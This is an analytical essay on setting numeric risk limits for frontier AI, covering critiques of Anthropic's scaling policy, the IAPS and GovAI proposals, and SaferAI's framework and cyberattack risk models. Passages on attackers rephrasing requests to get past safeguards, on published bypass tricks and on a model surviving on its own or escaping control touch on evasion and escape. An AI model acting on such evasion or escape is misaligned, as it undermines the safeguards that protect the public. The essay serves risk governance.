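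Anthropic still accepted some risk, without saying how much. It promised to release an ASL-3 model only after expert testers had failed to get help from it that would significantly enable a catastrophe. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic also aimed to make theft of an ASL-3 model "unlikely" for criminals and terrorists and expensive for states, and it saw a "significant risk" of catastrophe if a malicious or careless actor obtained one. The risk it accepted from theft is the probability of theft multiplied by the probability that theft leads to catastrophe, but readers cannot calculate it because Anthropic described both only in words.

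### Campos's comparison with ISO 31000

Campos set out his criticism in an essay called "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong" in autumn 2023, when he was helping to write AI standards in European and international bodies. He compared ISO 31000, a general international standard on risk management, with the template that had inspired Anthropic's policy. The template came from ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and is now called METR.

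Under ISO 31000, an organisation begins by specifying how much and what type of risk it may take. It then estimates each risk, compares the estimate with those criteria, and decides whether to add safeguards, study the risk further or reconsider the activity. ARC Evals' template instead begins with the abilities that would make it unsafe to continue. One example was the ability to make most people with a life sciences degree as effective at developing a bioweapon as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable if a model could do this for only 10% of them. He argued that nobody can answer without first deciding how large a risk of mass death is acceptable.

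Campos argued that this decision has to combine a severity with a likelihood. The likelihood could be a broad band covering an order of magnitude or more, but it could not be a word such as "unlikely". Anthropic had called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the outside world. Campos pointed out that this could mean a chance of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He doubted that Anthropic could demonstrate a chance below 1 in 1,000, and he found 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 alarmingly high.

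Campos's example of a properly stated level was a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity. Elsewhere in the essay he used a 1% chance of the same outcome. He recommended neither figure and gave no time period for either, although ISO 31000 lists time among the things to consider. If the 0.1% were a yearly limit, it would allow at least 82,000 expected deaths a year, a thousand times as many as Russell's limit on extinction.

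Campos also asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and he reported answers above 1% and up to 5%. This is weak evidence, because he did not say how many people he asked or how they reached their answers, and his acquaintances were probably more worried than most experts.

He suggested a better exercise, in which an independent body would choose a panel of forecasters and specialists in AI and risk management. The panel would estimate the yearly chance that particular states steal an ASL-3 model, and then the chance that a stolen model leaks or helps someone build a bioweapon. If, for example, it put the chance of theft at 10%, the chance that a stolen model then reaches terrorists at 5%, and the chance that they use it to kill 1,000 people or more at 2%, the chance of such an attack would be 1 in 10,000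 a year. If each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 in 370 to 1 in 270,000. The public would still learn more from a panel's estimate than from the word "unlikely".

The comparison with ISO 31000 shows that Anthropic left out a step that ordinary risk management includes, but it does not help in choosing a numeric limit. Organisations set their own criteria under the standard, so a company that wrote down a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe as its limit would have completed the step. Campos considered the standard insufficient and reported that risk experts in the medical device industry thought it extremely weak.

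He also overstated how strictly other industries apply numeric limits. He treated the American benchmark for core damage as a requirement, which it is not. Practice among companies is even less consistent. For *General Knowledge*, a 2016 study of risk limits for the pipeline industry, Rose, Flamberg and colleagues sent a questionnaire to about 100 American pipeline operators. Of the 24 that replied, only 9 had defined an unacceptable level of risk, most often with relative scores or a risk matrix.

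Another of Campos's objections would apply equally to a numeric limit. ARC Evals' template allowed a developer to exceed its own restrictions if it feared that more reckless competitors would otherwise get ahead. Anthropic adopted a narrower version of this exception, for use only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. Campos thought that every company would see itself as the responsible one, and that the exception would therefore defeat the commitment.

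### The replies from defenders

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied in the comments that he agreed the existing policies were insufficient. He found the essay frustrating because he thought the real disagreement was over whether adopting such policies now would make stronger regulation easier or harder to pass later. He expected it to become easier, because AI's growing economic impact would give legislators repeated chances to act. He suggested that Campos must believe AI would advance too fast for those chances to arise. Hubinger had already argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that good scaling policies were a necessary first step towards the pause in AI development that many campaigners wanted.

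Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the template, took a similar position in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, though he was not answering Campos. He thought Anthropic's policy reduced risk by making safeguards urgent and a pause more likely, and that voluntary policies could not replace regulation.

Campos had anticipated the defence that these policies were first versions and would become stricter. He asked for an example of any industry where that had happened within five years, and said that aviation had taken decades and many crashes. Holden Karnofsky, who had spent months promoting such policies and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, replied to him in another discussion. He endorsed the defence and argued that a single company can revise its policy much faster than an industry can revise a standard.

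He was right about the pace. Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, and version 3.1, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in April 2026. In December 2025, however, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still found no quantitative risk tolerance in the company's policy.

Hubinger and Karnofsky argued that an imperfect policy was better than none. This is compatible with Campos's main point, since a first version could have included a provisional number. Anthropic's text contains a better explanation for leaving one out. In an appendix on misuse, the company wrote that it would have to define an "unacceptable threshold" of added risk, and acknowledged disagreement about both the current risk and how large an increase would matter.

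### The range cited by IAPS

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) suggested that developers define thresholds so specifically that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. In the IAPS study *Responsible Scaling* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues compared Anthropic's policy with the parts of this guidance they considered essential. They praised its commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready, but thought experts could easily disagree about what counted as a "significant increase" in risk.

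They proposed a numeric threshold as the remedy, though the British government had not asked for one. The government allowed quantitative or qualitative criteria, gave ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as an example, and stated that the document was not policy for anyone to enforce.

The range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year comes from the regulatory part of Rose and Flamberg's team's pipeline study, compiled from more than a dozen countries. Anderson-Samways and colleagues chose events with 1,000 or more deaths to match Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe. They gave no probability for the other part of that definition, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They wanted proportionally lower limits for events that kill 10,000, 100,000 or a million people. If the limit for 1,000 deaths were 1 in 10,000, the limit for a million deaths would be 1 in 10 million.

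The strictest limit in the range is a Czech one for hazardous facilities, which many of them may be unable to meet. The most permissive is one that Britain's Health and Safety Executive set in 1991 and that the International Maritime Organization still uses for some purposes. According to Anderson-Samways and colleagues, the Executive later made it ten times stricter. Rose and colleagues instead say that the looser British limit applies to a cluster of industrial plants and the stricter one to a single plant. A company that borrows from the British limits must therefore decide whether an AI model is more like a single plant or a cluster.

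The looser figure comes from a study of Canvey Island, where several hazardous plants already existed. After long public and official scrutiny, the government judged the risk there just tolerable, at one accident with 500 or more deaths every 5,000 years. Halving the frequency for twice as many deaths gives 1 in 10,000 per year for 1,000 deaths.

Rose and colleagues found that most countries in their survey had adapted British or Dutch criteria. Small changes to those criteria can matter for large accidents. The Brazilian states of São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro both allow an accident with 100 or more deaths once in 100,000 years, but Rio uses a steeper F-N line. At 1,000 deaths, São Paulo allows one accident in a million years and Rio about one in 3 million. In 1978 the Dutch province of Groningen went further and proposed to treat more than 1,000 deaths as unacceptable at any frequency.

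For events of the same size, the most permissive limit in the survey by Ehrhart and colleagues is a hundred times stricter than the most permissive one IAPS cites. A developer could justify almost any limit within these ranges by choosing which precedent to follow. Anderson-Samways and colleagues called their suggestion very tentative and wanted a government or industry body to eventually set standard thresholds.

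### Added risk, before safeguards

Like Koessler and colleagues, Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted marginal risk stated in absolute terms, such as an added 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe. They objected to Anthropic's provisional idea for ASL-4, the next level up. Under that idea, a model might reach ASL-4 when AI became the "primary source" of risk in a field such as biological weapons. They took this to mean that the risk from AI would equal all other risk in the field. If advances in biotechnology raised the other risk to 10% a year, the risk from AI would also have to reach 10% before the stronger safeguards applied. A company could also choose whichever study of the baseline risk suited it best.

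An absolute threshold does not change with the baseline, but someone still has to estimate which attacks would have failed without AI. Anthropic had already dealt with part of the baseline problem by excluding other companies' language models from its policy's baseline, so that one dangerous model could not be used to justify another.

IAPS also used the numbers for a different purpose than the regulators who set them. It suggested that a model should enter ASL-4 when its yearly risk *before safeguards* exceeds a figure chosen from the range, and ASL-3 at a hundredth of that figure. The Canvey Island limit applied to the risk that remained after safety measures. A reactor without emergency cooling or containment would presumably fail such a limit too, and regulators permit reactors because they have those systems.

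A threshold of 1 in 10,000 is a cautious trigger for safeguards, but it does not cap the risk the public bears once they are in place. Suppose a model would add a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe without safeguards, and the ASL-4 measures prevent nine out of ten such catastrophes. The remaining risk is 1 in 1,000, ten times the figure that triggered the measures, and IAPS set no separate number for how much remaining risk is acceptable. It also wanted separate thresholds for different kinds of risk, such as biological and cyber misuse, without a cap on their total.

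This distinction also affects the IAPS claim that Anthropic's thresholds were probably too high. The claim relies on a baseline risk above 1% a year for a bioweapons disaster with more than 1,000 deaths. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took this figure from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), which describes its estimates as rough. AI risk equal to that baseline would be at least 100 times the permissive end of the range. But a model just below ASL-4 would already have ASL-3 safeguards, and if these stopped 99% of the danger, the remaining risk would be about 1 in 10,000. Anthropic had also listed other possible routes into ASL-4, including a model that could cause millions of deaths if released without safeguards, so ASL-4's stronger measures might have applied earlier.

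IAPS wanted outside auditors to check compliance by verifying a company's test results from ASL-3 upwards, whereas Anthropic had planned external audits only from ASL-4. An auditor could confirm that a model passed half of Anthropic's autonomy tasks, where passing a task meant succeeding once in ten tries. But Anderson-Samways and colleagues acknowledged that such a score is difficult to express as a risk to society. They asked companies to connect their tests to yearly probabilities but gave no method for doing so. SaferAI later tried to provide one.

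## The Centre for the Governance of AI on how to derive a limit

In June 2024 Koessler and colleagues proposed a general method for choosing a risk limit and connecting it to the tests that AI companies run. They deliberately did not suggest a limit. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose one, because the harm would fall largely on the public. The figures in their paper, such as a 0.01% rise in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon, are only illustrations.

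The Centre for the Governance of AI advises companies to set a risk limit, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. It recommends giving risk limits a larger role if estimates of AI risk become more reliable.

### Two ways to use a limit

Other industries mostly use limits directly, as ISO 31000 describes. An AI company doing the same would compare its estimate of the risk with the limit before starting a large training run or releasing a model. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to stop the project, or it might only have to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release.

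To use the limit indirectly, the company relies on a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a hazard leads to harm. It works backwards from the limit to find the level of ability at which an AI model would exceed it, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals in a similar way.

Suppose a company accepts an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people or more, and assumes in its risk model that ten groups attempt one each year. Its AI model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 100,000. If experts judge that an AI model able to troubleshoot laboratory work would raise that chance by 1 in 10,000, the company sets a capability threshold at that ability and requires safeguards that prevent at least nine in ten of the extra successful attacks. If a hundred groups try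 each year, the safeguards have to prevent 99 in 100. The right threshold therefore depends on how many groups attempt attacks as well as on what the AI model can do.

Companies based their first capability thresholds mostly on whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not on how likely that was. Koessler and colleagues point out that this can make a threshold too strict, for instance where attackers have no access to the model. It can also leave a company with a much looser threshold for hacking than for biology unintentionally. A common limit, such as a number of expected deaths, would let the company compare the two.

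### Choices that come before the number

A regulator first has to decide which harms the limit should cover. It could cover all deaths, or it could treat deaths from biological attacks separately from deaths caused by hacking a power grid. Deaths are a sensible starting point because they are easier to count than disinformation or discrimination, but Koessler and colleagues warn against neglecting harms that are harder to count.

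A limit on harm within 12 months would suit companies' yearly planning, but developing a biological weapon can take several years. If a group got crucial help from a model in 2027 and attacked in 2030, the limit would not cover the attack. A regulator could count the attack toward 2027, but would then have to wait years to check that year's risk estimate against what happened. The limit probably needs no geographic boundary.

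The starting point for causation is the legal "but-for" test, under which a model causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This test alone would include a vast number of remote effects, so the limit might cover only direct ones. Attacks by criminals who used the model would then count, but harm to workers who lost their jobs to AI would not. The test also has a well-known gap when two companies have released equally helpful models and an attacker could have succeeded with either. Removing either model alone would not have prevented the attack, so a regulator who relied only on the test would hold neither company responsible.

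The last choice is between total and marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. Where AI creates the danger, as with a system that escapes human control, the risk without AI is zero, so the two measures are equal. They leave open whether a company should allow for the models it expects its competitors to release. If companies did this, each could justify reckless behaviour by saying its rivals were about to do the same.

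### What the rocket-launch limits covered

The fewer scenarios a limit covers, the stricter it should be, because those scenarios make up less of the total risk. Koessler and colleagues illustrate this with rocket launches in the United States, where a single limit of 1 in 10,000 replaced three separate limits of 30 in a million each. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) shows that the change made more difference than one would expect from the small rise in the total, from 90 to 100 in a million.

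These limits apply to the expected number of casualties per launch, not to the probability of an accident. A launch at the limit could have a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring one person, or a 1 in a million chance of injuring a hundred. The FAA also rounds the result to one significant figure, so a launch with a calculated risk of 149 in a million passes, although this is about two-thirds more than the old limits allowed in total. ACTA, a company that analyses launch risks, objected that the difference between 100 and 149 in a million was real. The FAA replied that the calculations were too uncertain to support a second significant figure.

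The combined limit also allowed a single hazard to account for all of the permitted risk. The FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* reports an estimated risk of 86 in a million for one Falcon 9 launch. Almost all of this came from debris, mainly because the first stage was to fly back to Cape Canaveral. The launch posed almost no risk from toxic gas or blast, but it needed a waiver because its risk was nearly three times the separate limit for debris. It would have met the combined limit, which was still in force in August 2026 according to *Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the official online edition of American federal regulations.

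An AI regulator would face the same choice. Suppose it sets separate limits of 1 in 30,000 for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model with a biological risk of 1 in 15,000 and no other risks would fail, but it would pass a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. Separate limits prevent one danger from accounting for all of the permitted risk. They also give companies a reason to split a danger into many small categories, each with its own limit, unless the regulator also caps the total.

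### Three sources for a number

Regulators have mainly set numeric risk limits in three ways: by looking at the risks people already accept, by copying limits from other industries, and by weighing costs against benefits.

British regulators have considered the risks that people accept in everyday activities such as driving. This comparison fits AI poorly in one respect, because drivers choose to drive and benefit from it themselves, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used AI.

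Most regulators appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this suits AI, because its benefits may not be comparable to those of any other industry. Copying works better for rockets, because commercial and military rockets are similar machines that often fly from the same sites. The FAA based its original limit on the Air Force's. After more than 5,000 launches, the Air Force raised its limit, and the FAA then did the same. When the rocket company Blue Origin asked for a limit of 1 in 1,000, the FAA refused, partly because too few launches had flown safely at risks above 1 in 10,000. Frontier AI has no older counterpart with a comparable record.

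Koessler and colleagues think the remaining method, cost-benefit analysis, may be necessary for AI, even though few regulators have done it systematically. In their main example, maritime regulators estimated aviation's revenue per death, using revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. If airlines earned $1 billion per death, a type of shipping that earned $20 billion would be allowed up to 20 deaths. Even this method relies on aviation for its central judgement of how much benefit justifies a death, and AI companies' revenue would leave out many of AI's benefits, such as advances in basic science.

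The analysis also requires deciding how much weight to give the cost of safeguards and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. The Dutch nuclear limit is especially cautious about large accidents. Its steep F-N line allows an accident with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years but one with 1,000 deaths only once in a billion years.

Ziosi and colleagues are more sceptical of cost-benefit analysis. They consider it poorly suited to activities where safety is critical and uncertainty is high, because it deals poorly with public goods and with harms that are hard to quantify. Their criticism is fair, but it applies to any attempt to decide how much risk AI's benefits justify. A regulator who copied a limit from aviation would still be making that judgement without explaining how they reached it.

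### Four objections and the replies

Koessler and colleagues accept that the main weakness of risk limits is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. Incident data is lacking, the worst outcomes are rare, and some routes to disaster may not have occurred to anyone. They argue that methods can improve, especially if companies collect data on near misses and small harms, and that decisions should depend on the estimates only as far as their quality allows.

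Methods have since become more detailed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then use a model's test scores to estimate how it would change factors such as the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and a computer simulation combines their estimates into a range for the overall risk. The result still depends on expert judgement, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. They add that loss of control is especially hard to measure because there is no relevant historical data.

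Rocket launches show that a limit can be useful even when the estimates are rough. The Delta II rocket had failed nine times in 227 launches, yet the FAA reports that valid methods give an average chance of failure from under 2% to over 4%. For a new rocket that has flown twice without failing, one standard method gives 28%, with about a one in five chance that the true figure is at least double. The FAA applies its limit anyway and grants waivers for exceptions. Errors of this size would probably not rule out a strict limit for AI, but errors of a factor of a hundred would, and they are easy to imagine when an estimate multiplies several expert guesses.

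Koessler and colleagues also address the objection that AI models, like electricity, have so many uses that developers cannot foresee all the consequences and should not have to prevent them. They answer that courts already deal with this problem by not always holding people liable for harms they cause. A regulator can likewise decide which effects count. The case for a limit is strongest where a single event could cause great harm and the developer supplies the model directly to the user. Their reply works well for a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot, but less well for gradual harms with many causes, which a limit of this kind would mostly leave out.

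As with Russell's proposal, a limit would give companies a reason to report low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors. A company could also divide a risk into steps and have different people estimate different steps. For a biological attack, separate assessors could judge how much a model helps with coming up with the idea, acquiring the pathogen, growing it, preparing it as a weapon and releasing it.

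Dividing the work makes it harder for any one assessor to steer the total towards a convenient figure, but the total will still be too low if the company chooses optimists for every step. If each of five assessors gives half the true probability, the result is 32 times too low. Separate assessors may also overlook connections between steps, for example that a group skilled enough to acquire a pathogen is more likely than most to be able to grow it. The workbook in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) includes instructions to allow for such dependencies, which is difficult for someone who sees only one step. A regulator would probably need at least one independent assessor who sees the whole chain.

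The remaining objection is that people disagree about the values behind any limit, including how much to spend to save a life, how much future generations matter and how cautious to be. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model, and that the difficulty is a reason to start the discussion early. The judgement is indeed unavoidable, but people who tolerate a release with an unstated risk may well reject the same risk once they see it as a number, so a public limit could be harder to agree on than the present practice.

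### Why a limit should inform the decision

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk limits should inform decisions for now but not determine them, because the estimates are unreliable. For example, a company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows more risk than its limit, but still keep the threshold because the capability has large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. The American nuclear regulator reached a similar conclusion about its own numerical objectives in 1990.

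This flexibility weakens one of their own arguments for limits, that a figure chosen in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. A company with a finished model to sell can usually find a reason to doubt an unwelcome estimate. The problem is smaller if a company that exceeds the limit must explain its reasons to a regulator with a veto, but the limit may change very little if the company only has to tell its own board.

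### What other experts think

Experts surveyed in autumn 2024 agreed with much of this, but not with the order of priorities. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's expert network, and 166 took part, though many skipped some questions. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average scores for the statements closest to the points above.

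| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a limit | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable estimates makes limits hard to set and check | 1.23 |
| Risk limits should inform the decision to release a system | 1.22 |
| Limits from other industries might not apply to AI | 0.82 |
| Regulators should base limits on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Regulators should base limits on those in other industries | 0.61 |
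| Regulators should base limits on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Companies should use risk limits to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Because estimates are unreliable, limits should not be part of a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
| Regulators should base limits on the risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |

The respondents supported the direct use of limits more strongly than the indirect use, which Koessler and colleagues put first. The wording may explain part of the gap, because "inform" is weaker than "set". Respondents from companies were also less favourable than the rest to basing capability thresholds on risk limits, with an average of −0.08 against 0.70. The average response on strict decision rules was zero, which favours neither side.

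The respondents also did not share the view that regulators are the best people to choose the limit. They opposed leaving the choice to companies alone (−1.43) or, less strongly, to governments alone (−0.42), and preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They only moderately supported (0.62) expressing thresholds of any kind as numbers or numerical ranges. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement.

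The survey is not an independent test of the method, because Jonas Schuett worked on both publications and Markus Anderljung, another of the three researchers behind the method, responded to the survey. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool at all, and that their questions may have implied that thresholds are suitable.

By April 2026 the link between capability thresholds and harm was still weak. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' thresholds mostly described what a model might make possible and often ignored outside factors, such as who would want to misuse it. This makes safeguards hard to justify, because nobody can say how much harm they should prevent. The thresholds also often lacked a safety margin for testing errors or for safeguards that users bypass, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose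 AI calls for one.

They also raise the problem of how to judge a model's risks together, which the method leaves largely open. Companies usually decide on each risk separately and give no rule for the total. Some industries accept an increase in one risk if another falls by at least as much. Under such a rule, an AI company could offset a higher chance of biological attacks by helping to prevent cyberattacks. Comparing the two would require a common measure for pandemic deaths and financial losses. If regulators reject such offsets, one unacceptable risk would be enough to block a model, however safe it was otherwise. Ziosi and colleagues do not choose between these approaches.

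## SaferAI's risk tolerance and its translation into tests

In February 2025 SaferAI, the nonprofit that Campos founded, published *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a method for turning a risk limit into tests that an AI company can run. The developer first sets the limit, called a risk tolerance, then works out how capable a model can become before it needs safeguards and how well those safeguards have to work. The framework sets no firm limit of its own. It mentions a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure only to show how a developer might word a limit.

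### Two ways to word a limit

Campos and colleagues prefer a limit that gives a probability, an amount of harm and a period, such as their invented example of a 1% yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage. They describe such a limit as probability times severity, but a limit on the product would work differently. A 0.9% yearly chance of losing $1 trillion would pass the limit in their example because it is below 1%, even though the expected harm would be $9 billion a year. To rule that out, a developer would need several limits for different amounts of damage, as on an F-N curve, or a separate limit on expected harm.

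When severity is hard to quantify, the framework allows a developer to describe a harmful scenario in words and limit its probability. The infrastructure example does this but does not define "damage", so a disabled pump at a small waterworks and a week-long national blackout would both count. A limit of 10% per year might be strict for the pump but would be extremely lax for the blackout.

Campos and colleagues compare AI with aviation, citing a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, which they convert to one catastrophic event per 114,155 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The infrastructure example allows a 10% chance a year, or roughly one event every ten years, which is about 11,000 times as often. But a language model with millions of users is more like a fleet than a single aircraft. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, a particular failure condition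 at the limit has a 0.3% chance of occurring each year, and 10% is about 33 times that. The aviation limit also applies to each failure condition separately, although Campos and colleagues present it as a limit on all catastrophic accidents. If each aircraft had 100 such conditions, all at the limit, the fleet's yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 26%. The 10% example is stricter by that measure, though a long blackout could harm far more people than an air crash.

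Under the framework, regulators are responsible for choosing the limit through a democratic process. Until they do, developers are expected to set and publish their own limits, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

An earlier SaferAI post, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, argues that developers already have risk limits but don't state them. It describes a typical conversation about whether the safeguards Anthropic planned for ASL-3 models are good enough. One person fears a scenario that could kill more than a million people. The other puts its chance at about 5% and, when asked, calls that acceptable because the risk of inaction seems at least as high. They disagree about how much risk to accept, which no test of the model could settle.

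### From the limit to the safeguards

The framework relies on two kinds of measurement. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A *key control indicator* is a measure of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of harmful requests it blocks. A risk model links both to the limit, so any two of the three determine the third. For instance, a developer can use the limit and the model's test score to calculate how effective the safeguards must be.

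An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the limit is a 10% yearly chance of damage to critical infrastructure, and attackers make 400 attempts a year with a model's help. Assume that the attempts succeed or fail independently and that none would succeed without the model. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^400. Setting this equal to 10% gives the highest permissible value of *p*:

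*p* = 1 − 0.9^(1/400) ≈ 0.026%.

Suppose experts conclude from the model's hacking score that each attempt would have a 0.1% chance of success without safeguards. The yearly chance of damage would then be 33%. To lower the chance per attempt to 0.026%, the safeguards must stop about 74% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

The developer can also start from its safeguards and calculate how capable a model it can release. If its best safeguards stop only half of such attempts, it can release a model that would give each attempt at most a 0.053% chance of success without safeguards. Campos and colleagues expect safeguards to be the limiting factor often, because few exist against the most consequential risks. A developer that cannot reach the required level of control must pause development.

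The result is sensitive to errors in the inputs. The table shows how it changes when one input at a time is varied by a factor of ten.

| Change to the example | Highest permissible success rate per attempt | Share of otherwise successful attempts that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.026% | 74% |
| 4,000 attempts a year | 0.0026% | 97.4% |
| 40 attempts a year | 0.26% | None |
| Unprotected success rate of 1% | 0.026% | 97.4% |
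| Unprotected success rate of 0.01% | 0.026% | None |
| Yearly limit of 1% | 0.0025% | 97.5% |

A developer cannot measure in a laboratory how many attempts attackers will make. If it installs safeguards that stop 74% of attempts and attackers make 4,000, the yearly chance of damage is 65%. If they make only 40, the chance is about 4% even without safeguards, and the developer has restricted its users unnecessarily.

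The developer also has to convert the 74% into something a tester can measure. A safeguard that blocks 74% of harmful requests would stop far fewer than 74% of attackers, because they can rephrase a request and try again. If each attacker tries ten times and the safeguard judges each request independently, it must block 97% of requests to stop 74% of attackers. If someone publishes a trick that always gets past the safeguard, it may stop almost no attackers.

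Campos and colleagues want control indicators for both security against theft and safeguards on use. In their fictional $500 million example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, needs "security level 3", a RAND Corporation standard for protecting a model's files. Protection against theft could not keep the risk below the limit by itself, since an attacker might use the model through its public interface.

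To check compliance, the framework requires developers to repeat their tests during training and after release, and to put as much effort into drawing out a model's abilities as real attackers would. Independent parties would review the test methods and run their own tests. The developer would set the limit, build the risk model and plan the safeguards before the final training run, while commercial pressure to cut corners is lower.

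Translating the risk tolerance into tests depends on the risk model, and nobody had a good one in February 2025. Campos and colleagues acknowledged that existing methods could not rigorously show that a given level of control would keep risk below a limit.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI began to fill this gap by modeling cyberattacks. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues published models of nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The attacks range in sophistication from an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 diverting a company's invoice payments to espionage by a leading state. They include ransomware attacks on small and large firms and the sabotage of small and large electricity networks. Murray (2025) had already tried the approach on a single part of an attack, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative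 Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*.

Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. For ransomware attacks on small firms without AI, the calculation is:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The 6.4% is itself the product of the estimated chances of success at nine uncertain steps. Murray and colleagues divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what hackers do. They estimated, for example, a 60% chance of getting into the network and a 50% chance of then running malicious code there.

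Murray and colleagues made a rough check of this baseline. The model implies that the ten groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. They make up about a thirtieth of the people thought to carry out such attacks, so all of them together would collect about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported $813 million for 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but the check covers only attacks without AI and only the ransom part of the estimate.

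To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They asked experts how likely a step in an attack was to succeed if the attacker had an AI model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine took part. Each gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence in that range, then revised their answers after a group discussion. The small-firm ransomware model alone had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so a full set of answers required 50 estimates from each expert in each round.

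This was too slow to repeat for the other eight risk models, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware risk model, where they could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences compound, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI model, which makes little sense when the stronger model can do everything the weaker one can.

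The best AI models of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and a model able to solve every task in both benchmarks increased it further. Expected damage rose the most for invoice fraud by amateurs, because AI helps with researching victims and writing convincing emails. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios. The researchers chose attacks in which they expected AI to help, so the share of attacks made more damaging by AI may be smaller for cybercrime in general.

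Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the fall comes from how they expressed uncertainty. If the baseline for an attack is a 90% chance of $1 million in damage and a 10% chance of $20 million, the average is $2.9 million. An expert who gives a narrow range around $1 million for the same attack with AI reduces that average by about two-thirds, perhaps only because the range leaves out the rare expensive cases. Murray and colleagues noticed this pattern in the answers.

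### How wide the estimates are

The researchers combined the answers in a computer simulation that drew 100,000 random samples from the experts' ranges. For ransomware attacks on small firms, the simulated experts' answers gave the following estimates of yearly damage.

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
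| A model that solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely value nearly doubles between the two rows, but the range within each row spans a factor of about 100 or 200. Under a limit of $500 million a year, the most likely value in either row would comply, but the 95th percentile would not. A regulator would therefore have to specify how confident a developer must be that the risk is below the limit, and this choice could matter more than the limit itself. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and recommend them for comparisons, such as which step of an attack defenders should concentrate on.

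These ranges also can't be compared directly with the limit SaferAI's framework prefers. They express uncertainty about the average yearly damage, whereas the limit concerns the chance that damage in a given year exceeds some amount. For ransomware, with over a hundred successful attacks a year, damage in a given year may be close to the average. For sabotage of a national grid, the average could be $100 million because of a 1% chance of losing $10 billion, in which case damage in most years would be far below the average.

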